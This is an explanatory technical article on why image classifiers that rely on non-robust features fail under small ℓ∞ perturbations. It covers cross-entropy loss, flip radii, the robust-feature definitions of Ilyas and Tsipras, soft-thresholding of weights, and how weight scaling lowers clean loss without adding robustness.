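# Why neural networks that rely on non-robust features fail under small ℓ∞ perturbations

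## Classifiers, cross-entropy loss and the ℓ∞ perturbation budget

An image classifier is a function that maps the numbers making up an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". A neural network can classify ordinary images with almost no error and still misclassify nearly all of them after a change to the pixels that most people would not notice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, includes for comparison a network with no special protection. This network correctly labels 94.78 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), but its accuracy falls to 0.0 per cent when an attacker may alter each colour value by up to about 3 per cent of its range.

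The same combination appears in a theorem in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024), which describes a network whose loss on clean data approaches zero while the fraction of inputs that an attacker can push into a wrong class approaches one. Stating the result requires some definitions, but a single weighted sum already shows much of what is odd about it.

### Class scores and the loss

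A ReLU network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After one or more such rounds, the network outputs a score for each of the k classes, F_1(x) to F_k(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. Li and Li use two layers and a slightly altered ReLU that has no corner at zero. For an input z between 0 and a small threshold ϱ, it outputs z³/(3ϱ²), and above the threshold it outputs z − 2ϱ/3.

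Training needs a measure of error that varies smoothly with the weights, and a count of mistakes does not. The usual choice starts from the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_j(x) = e^(F_j(x)) / (e^(F_1(x)) + … + e^(F_k(x)))

The cross-entropy loss on an input x with correct class y is −log p_y(x), and the clean loss is the average of this loss over unperturbed data. Standard training is gradient descent on the clean loss, which makes many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

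Cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between class scores. Suppose there are ten classes, the nine wrong ones tie, and the correct one leads them by an output margin of m. The loss is log(1 + 9e^(−m)), which is 2.30 when m is 0, 0.059 when m is 5 and 0.0004 when m is 10. It keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

A low clean loss limits how many inputs the network can misclassify. If the network misclassifies an input, some other class scores at least as high as the correct one, so p_y is at most one half and the loss on that input is at least log 2, about 0.69. A network with an average loss of 0.01 can therefore misclassify at most about 1.4 per cent of the data used to compute that average. The clean loss depends only on those data, so it does not constrain the scores for an image whose pixels differ slightly from those of a test image.

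### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Let x be an input with correct class y, and let δ be a list of changes, one for each number in x. Li and Li call x + δ an adversarial example if the network predicts a class other than y and no entry of δ is larger in size than ε, the perturbation budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class of a given input, for any way of measuring size. When the measure is the largest change to any one number, this size is the flip radius. A correctly classified input withstands every perturbation within the budget if its flip radius exceeds ε.

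Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the input unchanged is one of the permitted perturbations. It is also hard to compute, because the calculation must account for every permitted perturbation. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method is fast in all cases.

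Researchers estimate a network's robust accuracy by attacking it and counting the images it still classifies correctly. The standard attack is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used for both training and testing. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. It then moves every pixel one small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the budget, and repeats. If the attack finds a misclassified image, the network is not robust on that input. If it finds none, the network may be robust there, or the attack may have missed a misclassified image, for instance because the gradient can nearly vanish when the scores are large. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper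 bound on true robust accuracy.

There is some evidence that the bound is fairly tight. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it cannot rule out a rare point with much higher loss. Results from the leaderboard are more mixed. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones. One defence's robust accuracy fell from 18.50 per cent under AutoAttack to 7.40 per cent after further attacks. Another defence, close to the top of the table, fell from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent.

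A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a given input. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For one small five-layer network on RobustBench, the two bounds are close, at 32.24 per cent and 32.64 per cent, but that network classifies only 44.73 per cent of clean images correctly. More often the certified figure is much too low, according to Croce and colleagues, especially if certification played no part in the training. The unprotected network needs no certificate because its upper bound is zero, so its robust accuracy must also be zero.

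### Two ways of measuring a perturbation

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. An ℓ∞ budget therefore limits how much each number in the input can change, but not how many can change. If all d numbers change by ε, the ℓ∞ norm is ε, but the ℓ2 norm is ε√d, which is much larger when d is large.

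A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The customary ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing every number by that much gives the largest ℓ2 length the budget permits, √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The leaderboard's separate ℓ2 ranking for the same images allows a length of only 0.5, but an attacker can use all of it to change one number by half its range, so each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids.

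The budget of 8/255 is a multiple of 1/255 because a colour value is usually stored in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels spaced 1/255 apart. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences smaller than one level, because the camera or the file format discards them. That argument doesn't cover the usual budget of eight levels, which Croce and colleagues justify on the grounds that no permitted change should alter the true class of the image. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they use 4/255.

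For MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, Li and Li use a budget of 0.3. Anyone can see a change of that size, but it is acceptable because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people still read the digits without trouble. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for their own budget of 0.25.

"Too small to see" is thus a loose description of these budgets, and some researchers think the usual one is too large. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detection algorithms identify the altered images almost perfectly. This is a fair objection for security, where a system could reject the images it detects, but it is a weaker defense of the classifier, which still mislabels images that a person would label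 correctly.

### The worst change to a linear score

Take the simplest classifier there is, with two classes and one score,

w·x = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d,

which predicts the first class when the score is positive and the second when it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the terms w_iδ_i. With |δ_i| no larger than ε, each term is at most ε|w_i|, and it reaches that value when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as w_i. The attacker can do this for all the terms at once, because a change to one number uses up none of the allowance for the others. So the largest possible change to the score is

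ε(|w_1| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute weights. To bring down a positive score the attacker reverses all the signs. The prediction flips once ε‖w‖₁ reaches the size of the score, and hence the flip radius is |w·x| / ‖w‖₁.

(This ignores the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which protects very dark and very bright pixels a little.)

Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker's best move is straight along w, and the distance to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. Zhao derives both this formula and the ℓ∞ one from Hölder's inequality, which pairs each norm on the perturbation with a matching norm on the weights. With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to the correct class's lead over each rival. The ℓ∞ flip radius is the smallest value obtained by dividing each lead by the sum of the absolute differences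 between the two classes' weights.

Suppose w has 3,072 weights, each of size 1/√3072 (about 0.018), with any mixture of signs. Its ℓ2 length is 1, and its absolute weights add up to 55.4. At a budget of 8/255, the worst change to the score is 0.031 × 55.4, or about 1.74. If the attacker instead moves every input value by the full 8/255 but chooses each direction by coin toss, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change (one standard deviation) is only about 0.03. The two perturbations have the same ℓ∞ norm and ℓ2 length and differ only in their signs, but the worst-case one changes the score about 55 times as much as the random one typically does. The chance that coin tosses produce even a tenth of the worst change is below one in two million. This is why a network can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail when an attacker adds a pattern no stronger than the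 grain.

An input with a score of 1 lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from this classifier's boundary, but its ℓ∞ flip radius is only 1/55.4, or about 0.018, which is less than five of the 255 steps in the colour scale. If a weight vector of the same length had all its weight on a single pixel, the score would change by at most 0.031, and an attacker would have to move that pixel across its whole range to cancel a score of 1. With k equal weights and a total length of 1, the largest change is ε√k, so robustness depends on how many input values the score uses and whether each carries enough of the signal to survive a change of ε.

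### The linear explanation and the size of the input

The argument from the linear score goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues. They proposed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, and that designers choose parts such as the ReLU precisely because near-linear networks are easy to train. Before their paper, the common guess was that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps with overfitting. In their version of the argument, n inputs with weights of average magnitude m let the attacker change the score by εmn, which grows with n while the budget ε stays fixed.

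"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" first tried ℓ∞ perturbations on a linear model, logistic regression trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent at a budget of 0.25. For neural networks, the paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the attacked MNIST images. A maxout network trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2 per cent, which fits the idea that the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out.

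Networks do not seem to be linear across the whole budget, even though one-step attacks can succeed. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within a region of inputs where the same units stay active. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many such regions between ordinary images and their adversarial versions, and more in the attack direction than in random directions. The assumption behind the linear explanation is therefore false if taken literally, but a weaker form of it has held up better. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 by several methods and found that the average size of the loss gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of method. Their budget was only 0.5 per cent of the pixel range, and the gradient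 at a single point may predict vulnerability less well at 8/255.

Typical weights shrink like 1/√d as the number of inputs d grows, so the largest change a perturbation can cause grows like √d rather than d, as in the example with 3,072 weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a wide class of ReLU networks with random initial weights. To test it in trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per edge by copying pixels. The gradients still grew with √d after training, and vulnerability rose with them, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Strong enough regularisation, in this case training against attacks, removed the dependence on size.

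## What makes a feature robust or non-robust

A linear classifier is fragile under an ℓ∞ budget when its score adds up many input values that each carry little of the signal. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers use such values because they help predict the class. On their account, ordinary image datasets contain patterns that are highly predictive but easy to reverse with tiny changes, and training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them. The paper defines robust and non-robust features to make this claim precise, and much later work, including that of Li and Li, builds on the same distinction.

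### Useful features and robustly useful features

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a single number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a photograph looks. They shift and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, so that nobody can make a feature look better by multiplying it by ten. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

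E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E stands for the average over the data distribution. In words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. When the classes are equally common, this average is the ordinary correlation between the feature and the label, and so lies between −1 and 1.

Now let an attacker who knows the label change each input by any δ from a permitted set. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

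E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) calls the left-hand side the feature's robust usefulness. It is the correlation that remains when the attacker picks the worst δ for each input.

A useful, non-robust feature is one with ρ clearly above zero that is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Since even γ = 0 fails, its robust usefulness must be negative. The attacker must therefore be able to make the feature point, on average, to the wrong class, not just remove its signal. (A feature with a robust usefulness of exactly zero is neither robust nor non-robust.) For more than two classes, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a natural extension, in which a feature for one class is non-robust if the perturbed feature correlates with a different class instead.

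A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and takes the sign. Putting weight on any useful feature can lower the clean loss, whether or not the feature is robustly useful.

The definitions allow any function of the input, but most researchers who apply them to a trained network treat the outputs of the units in the last layer before the class scores as its features, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) does. Such a unit can mix several patterns, which exposes a loophole that Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, citing Goh. If a feature is the sum of a robust feature and a quantity that is unrelated to the label but that an attacker can change a lot, it still correlates with the label, and the attacker can make that correlation negative. The definition therefore counts the sum as a useful, non-robust feature, although all its information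 about the label comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues argue that their dataset experiments rule out this explanation for real images, because a classifier trained on such mixtures would not have worked on new photographs.

### The norm and the budget

Nothing in these definitions fixes the permitted set of perturbations, so "non-robust" is always short for "non-robust under perturbations of this kind and size". For a linear feature w·x the dependence is easy to work out. Let μ_i be the average of y·x_i, which measures how far input value i leans towards the correct class, and assume that the classes are equally common. Before scaling, the feature has usefulness w·μ. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower this by ε‖w‖₁ and an ℓ2 attacker by ε‖w‖₂, so the feature turns from robust to non-robust at a budget of

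w·μ / ‖w‖₁ for ℓ∞ perturbations, and w·μ / ‖w‖₂ for ℓ2 perturbations.

Every useful linear feature is thus robust for a small enough budget and non-robust for a large enough one.

A whole network's robustness also depends on the type and size of the perturbation. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary MNIST network that labels 99.31 per cent of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 94.67 per cent under ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5 and 46.36 per cent at length 2.5. Under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, accuracy fell to 29.45 per cent, and at 0.2 it fell to 0.05 per cent. Someone who tested this network only with short ℓ2 perturbations would conclude that it relies mostly on robust features.

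A feature's usefulness also depends on the data and the task. In one-class classification, a model trains on examples of a single class and must then recognise anything outside it. The non-robust features it learns are not always useful, according to *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024).

### One strong coordinate and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues also built a small artificial problem that contains both kinds of feature. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has d + 1 coordinates:

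- x_1 equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise;
- each of x_2, …, x_(d+1) is an independent normal variable with mean ηy and variance 1.

Let p be 0.95, d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. The sign of x_1 matches the label 95 per cent of the time, while the sign of a single weak coordinate matches it only 51.2 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak coordinates has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label 99.87 per cent of the time.

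An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak coordinate, which changes each mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The mean of their average is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the average has the right sign 0.13 per cent of the time. Each weak coordinate has moved by only 6 per cent of its standard deviation. The same budget can reduce x_1 from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign.

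By Ilyas and colleagues' definitions, x_1 has a usefulness of 0.90 and a robust usefulness of 0.84 at this budget. The average of the weak coordinates, scaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.95 and a robust usefulness of −0.95. The average is the better feature on clean data, so a classifier that only has to be accurate there should prefer it.

Averaging all 10,000 weak coordinates raised the accuracy from 51.2 to 99.87 per cent but did not improve robustness under ℓ∞ perturbations. The average turns non-robust at a budget of 0.03, just as a single coordinate does. No linear combination of coordinates can tolerate a larger budget than its most robust coordinate. A combination with weights w turns non-robust at a budget of w·μ / ‖w‖₁, which is, up to sign, a weighted average of the coordinates' means and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

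Pooling does help under an ℓ2 budget. The average of the weak coordinates becomes non-robust only when the perturbation has length η√d, which is 3, while x_1 becomes non-robust at 0.9. With a length of 1.5, an attacker can flip the sign of x_1 on every input. Spreading the same length over 10,000 coordinates moves each by only 0.015, and the sign of their average is still right about 93 per cent of the time. The "non-robust" feature of this model is therefore non-robust to ℓ∞ attacks of a certain size, but more robust than x_1 to ℓ2 attacks.

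In this model, whether x_1 counts as robust also depends on how its usefulness is measured. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.95, an attacker can lower the correlation between x_1 and the label from 0.90 to −0.05, so x_1 is non-robust by that measure. But the sign of x_1 still matches the label 95 per cent of the time, because the attack can shrink x_1 from 1 to 0.05 in magnitude but cannot change its sign. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) rates a feature by how well it classifies rather than by its correlation with the label, and x_1 remains robust on that measure.

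*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) uses another variant of the definition, which compares whole distributions. If the two classes have means 2.1ε apart on some coordinate, an attacker who moves each class by ε towards the other leaves a gap of 0.1ε, so the coordinate is robust when only the means count. But if the values vary widely within each class, the shifted distributions overlap almost completely and the coordinate is of little use. Conversely, if one class always has the value 0 and the other has −1 or +1 equally often, the means coincide, but no small perturbation can make the classes look alike. The correlation definition is enough for the rest of the argument because the features involved are simple sums.

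### Why high clean accuracy rules out robustness in this model

A cleverer combination of x_1 with the weak coordinates might be expected to do well on both counts. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none exists. If a classifier misclassifies at most a share τ of clean inputs, then its robust accuracy under any ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more is at most

τ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy therefore has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent clean accuracy has at most 76 per cent. As clean accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the bound on robust accuracy goes to zero.

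The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak coordinate and leaves x_1 alone. Afterwards the weak coordinates have exactly the distribution that they would have in a clean input of the other class. Call an input matched if x_1 and the weak coordinates point to the same class, and mismatched if they point to opposite classes. (To be exact, what counts is the class from which the weak coordinates were drawn.) A clean input is matched with probability p. Let a be the classifier's error rate on clean matched inputs and b its error rate on clean mismatched ones, so that

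clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

In a clean mismatched input it is x_1 that is wrong. The attack turns a matched input into a mismatched one in which x_1 is right. To the classifier the two look the same, but their true labels are opposite, so it is right on the attacked input exactly as often as it was wrong on the clean one, at a rate of b. By the same reasoning, it is right at a rate of a on inputs that started out mismatched. Hence

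accuracy under the attack = p·b + (1 − p)·a.

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p·b + p²·a/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this is at least the accuracy under the attack, which proves the bound. The clean error can only be small if b is fairly small, which means the classifier follows the weak coordinates whenever they disagree with x_1. The attack then makes them disagree on 95 per cent of inputs, and x_1 is correct on those inputs.

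The same perturbation rule defeats every accurate classifier for this data, so the attacker does not need to know anything about the classifier. This may partly explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. More data does not help, because the theorem covers even the best possible classifier for the distribution. The bound cannot be improved in general, because a classifier that uses x_1 alone has a clean error of 1 − p and a robust accuracy of p, which equals the bound.

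It is less clear how much this implies for photographs, because the conflict is built into the data. The only robust feature is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so no classifier could be both robust and nearly perfect. If x_1 were right 99.9 per cent of the time, the factor would be 999, and a classifier with 99.9 per cent clean accuracy could also have 99.9 per cent robust accuracy. The usual evidence that good robust features exist is that people recognise photographs perfectly well after such perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people cannot see, and that a network may rely on such features even where a robust alternative exists. Li and Li study this last possibility with a patch model that allows both a robust solution and a fragile one.

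### Weights that vanish below the budget

If weak coordinates are a liability under attack, the best robust classifier should presumably ignore some of them, and for linear classifiers there is an exact rule for which ones. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. When the classes are equally common, the linear classifier with the highest robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of ε gives coordinate i the weight

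- μ_i − ε if μ_i ≥ ε,
- 0 if μ_i lies between −ε and ε,
- μ_i + ε if μ_i ≤ −ε.

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. It pulls every mean towards zero by ε and sets to zero those that would cross it. (When one class is more common, the weights stay the same and only the cut-off for the score moves.)

The rule follows from the worst-case change to a linear score. Without an attack, the score w·x lies on average w·μ on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of ‖w‖₂. The attack takes away ε‖w‖₁, so the robust accuracy is Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, and

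s = (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂.

If each weight has the same sign as its mean, the numerator is the sum of the terms |w_i|(|μ_i| − ε). Putting weight on a coordinate with |μ_i| below ε adds a negative term to the numerator and increases the denominator, so it lowers s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, s is largest when the magnitudes of the weights on the remaining coordinates are proportional to |μ_i| − ε.

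Suppose 10,000 coordinates have mean 0.03 and four more have mean 1. The best classifier for clean data uses the means as weights and is right 99.98 per cent of the time, but its robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.06 is about 7 per cent. Soft-thresholding drops all 10,000 weak coordinates and weights the four strong ones equally, which lowers clean accuracy to 97.7 per cent but raises robust accuracy to 97.0 per cent. At a budget of 0.02, soft-thresholding would keep the weak coordinates but give each strong one 98 times the weight of a weak one, compared with 33 times in the clean-data classifier.

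Dobriban and colleagues show that with an ℓ2 budget, by contrast, the best classifier for two equally common classes is the same on clean data and under attack, so no coordinate is dropped. The ℓ∞ cut-off also depends on the classes. If a third class sits at zero, halfway between the other two, neighbouring classes are half as far apart, and an attacker needs half the budget to confuse them. A coordinate then needs a mean above 2ε to receive any weight, provided the best classifier of this linear kind ever predicts the middle class.

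The theorem covers only normally distributed classes and linear classifiers. Dobriban and colleagues describe the general case as highly nontrivial, and they find the best of all ℓ∞-robust classifiers only when the mean is nonzero in only one coordinate. A similar cut-off appears in real data, at least in a simple setting. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell MNIST 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that correlate very weakly with the label, whereas adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images, gave no weight to pixels below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. A classifier given standard training on just a few of the best-correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. After a certain point, each added pixel raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

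### Concentrated and spread signals

Soft-thresholding acts on each coordinate separately, so how much of a signal survives depends on how it is spread across the coordinates as well as on its overall strength. When the noise is the same in every direction, the best clean accuracy is Φ(β) regardless of the direction of μ, where β = ‖μ‖₂ is the signal's ℓ2 strength.

If the whole signal is in one coordinate, that coordinate has mean β, and an attacker must change it by β to erase the signal. If the signal is spread evenly over d coordinates, each has a mean of size β/√d, because the squares of the means must add up to β². The attacker can then erase the signal by shifting each coordinate toward zero by β/√d.

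| | In one coordinate | Spread evenly over d coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Best clean accuracy | Φ(β) | Φ(β) |
| ℓ2 length needed to erase the signal | β | β |
| ℓ∞ budget needed to erase the signal | β | β/√d |
| The same ℓ∞ budget for β = 3, d = 10,000 | 3 | 0.03 |

The last column, with β = 3, describes the weak coordinates of Tsipras and colleagues. In both layouts, reversing the signal takes a perturbation twice as large as erasing it does. Rotating the input space turns one layout into the other without changing clean accuracy or ℓ2 robustness, so the layouts differ only because an ℓ∞ budget depends on the choice of coordinate axes. For images, these axes are the individual colour values, which suit a file format but have no special connection with what the picture shows.

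Between these extremes, a signal of strength β spread evenly over k coordinates survives as long as β/√k is larger than ε, that is, when k is smaller than (β/ε)². For a signal of strength 1 and the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, k can be at most about 1,000 of the 3,072 colour values.

A feature can also be non-robust without being spread out in this sense. In Li and Li's model, every feature lies along a single coordinate axis of its patch, so the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of its direction both equal 1. The non-robust features are fragile because they are weak in each patch, but useful because many patches contain them. The arithmetic is much the same as for spread-out features, except that the sum runs over patches instead of pixels.

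### Spurious correlations, noise and fine detail

Non-robust features are easy to confuse with spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but break down when circumstances change. If nearly all the cows in a dataset stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand, a classifier may learn to rely on the colour of the ground, and will then misclassify a cow on a beach. Yet the colour of the ground is a robust feature by the definition above. If the average level of some colour channel differs by 0.2 between the two backgrounds, an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 cannot close the gap. The weak coordinates in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, still predict the label on new clean samples from the same distribution, and fail only when somebody tampers with the input. A feature can also be both spurious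 and non-robust, such as a faint pattern left by the one camera that took all the pictures of cows.

Noise in a finite training set also produces apparent features. In a sample of 1,000 images, a pixel unrelated to the label will typically show a correlation of about 0.03 with it, because chance correlations shrink only like one over the square root of the sample size. This is as large as the genuine correlation of a weak coordinate with η = 0.03, so standard training will put weight on both, although the unrelated pixel does not help on new images. Under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, such a pixel is not a useful feature, because usefulness refers to the whole distribution and not to the sample, though Tsipras and colleagues do speak of non-robust features that "arise from noise". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also distinguishes the features behind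 adversarial examples from mere overfitting or noise, because they predict the labels of natural data that the network has not seen. The two are hard to tell apart by looking, since *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) reports that useful, non-robust features look like random patterns to a human eye.

Perhaps the most common mistake is to confuse non-robustness with high spatial frequency, meaning fine detail in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes non-robust features as "low-amplitude, high-frequency directions", but only the low amplitude follows from the definitions. The weak signal of Tsipras and colleagues adds the same small offset to every coordinate. In an image, this is a slight, uniform brightening, which has the lowest possible frequency, yet an ℓ∞ budget of twice the offset reverses it. One-pixel-wide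 black and white stripes have the highest possible frequency, but to erase them an attacker would have to turn every pixel mid-grey, a change of 0.5, or about sixteen times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. High-frequency features may still be less robust in photographs, where fine detail tends to have less contrast than large shapes.

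## How larger weights lower the clean loss without adding robustness

A linear classifier that relies on many faint coordinates has a small flip radius, and multiplying all its weights by the same positive number does not change that radius. Scaling the weights up can therefore reduce the clean loss almost to zero without making the classifier any harder to attack. Li and Li's theorem comes from scaling up the weights of a hand-built network in this way.

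### The loss as a function of the weight scale

Take a linear classifier for two classes and multiply its weights by a positive factor γ, the weight scale. (This γ is unrelated to the one in "γ-robustly useful".) Every score grows by the same factor, so an input with an output margin of 3 at γ = 1 has a margin of 3γ, and its loss is

log(1 + e^(−3γ)).

The loss is 0.049 at γ = 1, 0.0025 at γ = 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁷ at γ = 5, although the classifier assigns each input the same class at all three scales.

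The loss falls like this only on inputs that the classifier gets right. An input with a margin of −3 has a loss of log(1 + e^(3γ)), which rises from 3.05 at γ = 1 to 15 at γ = 5. A single such input prevents the average loss from approaching zero. Suppose the classifier labels 999 of 1,000 training inputs correctly, each with a margin of 3, and one incorrectly, with a margin of −3. The average loss falls from 0.052 at γ = 1 to a minimum of 0.0079 near γ = 2.3, then rises to 0.015 by γ = 5.

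If the classifier gets every training input right, no scale γ is optimal, because increasing γ always lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as γ grows, but is never exactly zero for finite weights.

The loss has a finite minimum again when identical inputs have conflicting labels. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives an example with three copies of one input, two labelled as one class and the third as the other. The average loss is lowest when the majority class's logit is log 2 (about 0.69) higher than the other's, which gives the majority class a probability of two thirds.

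### Homogeneous networks

The same separation between loss and predictions holds in deeper networks, because the ReLU turns c·z into c times its output for z whenever c is positive. Take a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases, which are constants added to the weighted sums, and multiply every weight by c. The outputs of the first layer grow by a factor of c. The second layer applies weights that are c times larger to inputs that are c times larger, so its outputs grow by c², and the class scores at the end grow by c^L. A network with weights θ is called homogeneous of order L if its scores satisfy

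F(x; cθ) = c^L F(x; θ) for every c > 0.

All the class scores grow by the same positive factor, so the highest one stays the highest. The scaled network therefore predicts the same class as the original for every input, including perturbed ones, so all flip radii stay the same in any norm. The output margin does change. For example, making all the weights of a two-layer network five times larger raises a margin of 3 to 75. Dividing the output margin by the L-th power of the length of the weight vector gives the normalised margin, which is the same at every scale.

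In a homogeneous network, robustness therefore depends only on the direction of the weight vector, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) point out in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) use the same fact for untrained networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. They prove that, for any given input, a wide enough ReLU network of fixed depth with random weights very probably has an adversarial example at an ℓ2 distance of roughly 1/√d times the input's norm. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the random weights.

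Multiplying every weight by c multiplies the weighted sum in layer l by c^l, so the bias in that layer must also be multiplied by c^l for the output to scale evenly. For example, if the hidden units of a two-layer network contribute 1 to a score and the output bias is −2, the score is −1. Multiplying all weights and biases by 5 changes the hidden units' contribution to 25 and the output bias to −10, so the score becomes 15 and the prediction flips. If the output bias is multiplied by 25 instead, the score is 25 − 50 = −25 and the prediction stays the same. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2022) uses the term quasi-homogeneous for networks whose parameters must grow at different rates to scale the output evenly. These include networks with biases, residual connections or normalisation layers, and therefore most modern image classifiers.

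The smoothed ReLU that Li and Li use is not homogeneous. Between 0 and its threshold ϱ it is a cubic, so doubling a small input multiplies the output by eight, while far above the threshold doubling the input roughly doubles the output. Scaling the weights can therefore change a prediction. Suppose ϱ = 1, the first class's score is three times the output of a unit with input 1, and the second class's score is the output of a unit with input 2. The second class wins by 1.33 to 1, but if the first-layer weights double, the first class wins by 4 to 3.33. With an ordinary ReLU, the first class would win both times, by 3 to 2 and then 6 to 4. Multiplying ϱ by the same factor as the first-layer weights restores exact homogeneity. The lack of homogeneity also hardly matters when all active units are far above the threshold.

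A simpler way to scale the scores of any network, smoothed or not, is to multiply only the last layer's weights and biases by γ. This multiplies every score by γ and does not change any predictions.

Vardi and colleagues restate an earlier theorem about training homogeneous ReLU networks on two classes with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the total loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training input correctly, the loss tends to zero and the length of the weight vector grows without limit. The theorem also restricts the direction of the weight vector, and the network's robustness depends on that direction.

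### The loss after an attack

A larger scale γ raises the loss on an input that an attacker has pushed across the decision boundary, even though it lowers the loss on clean inputs. If the margin after the attack is −a at γ = 1, the loss at scale γ is log(1 + e^(aγ)), which is close to aγ when aγ is large.

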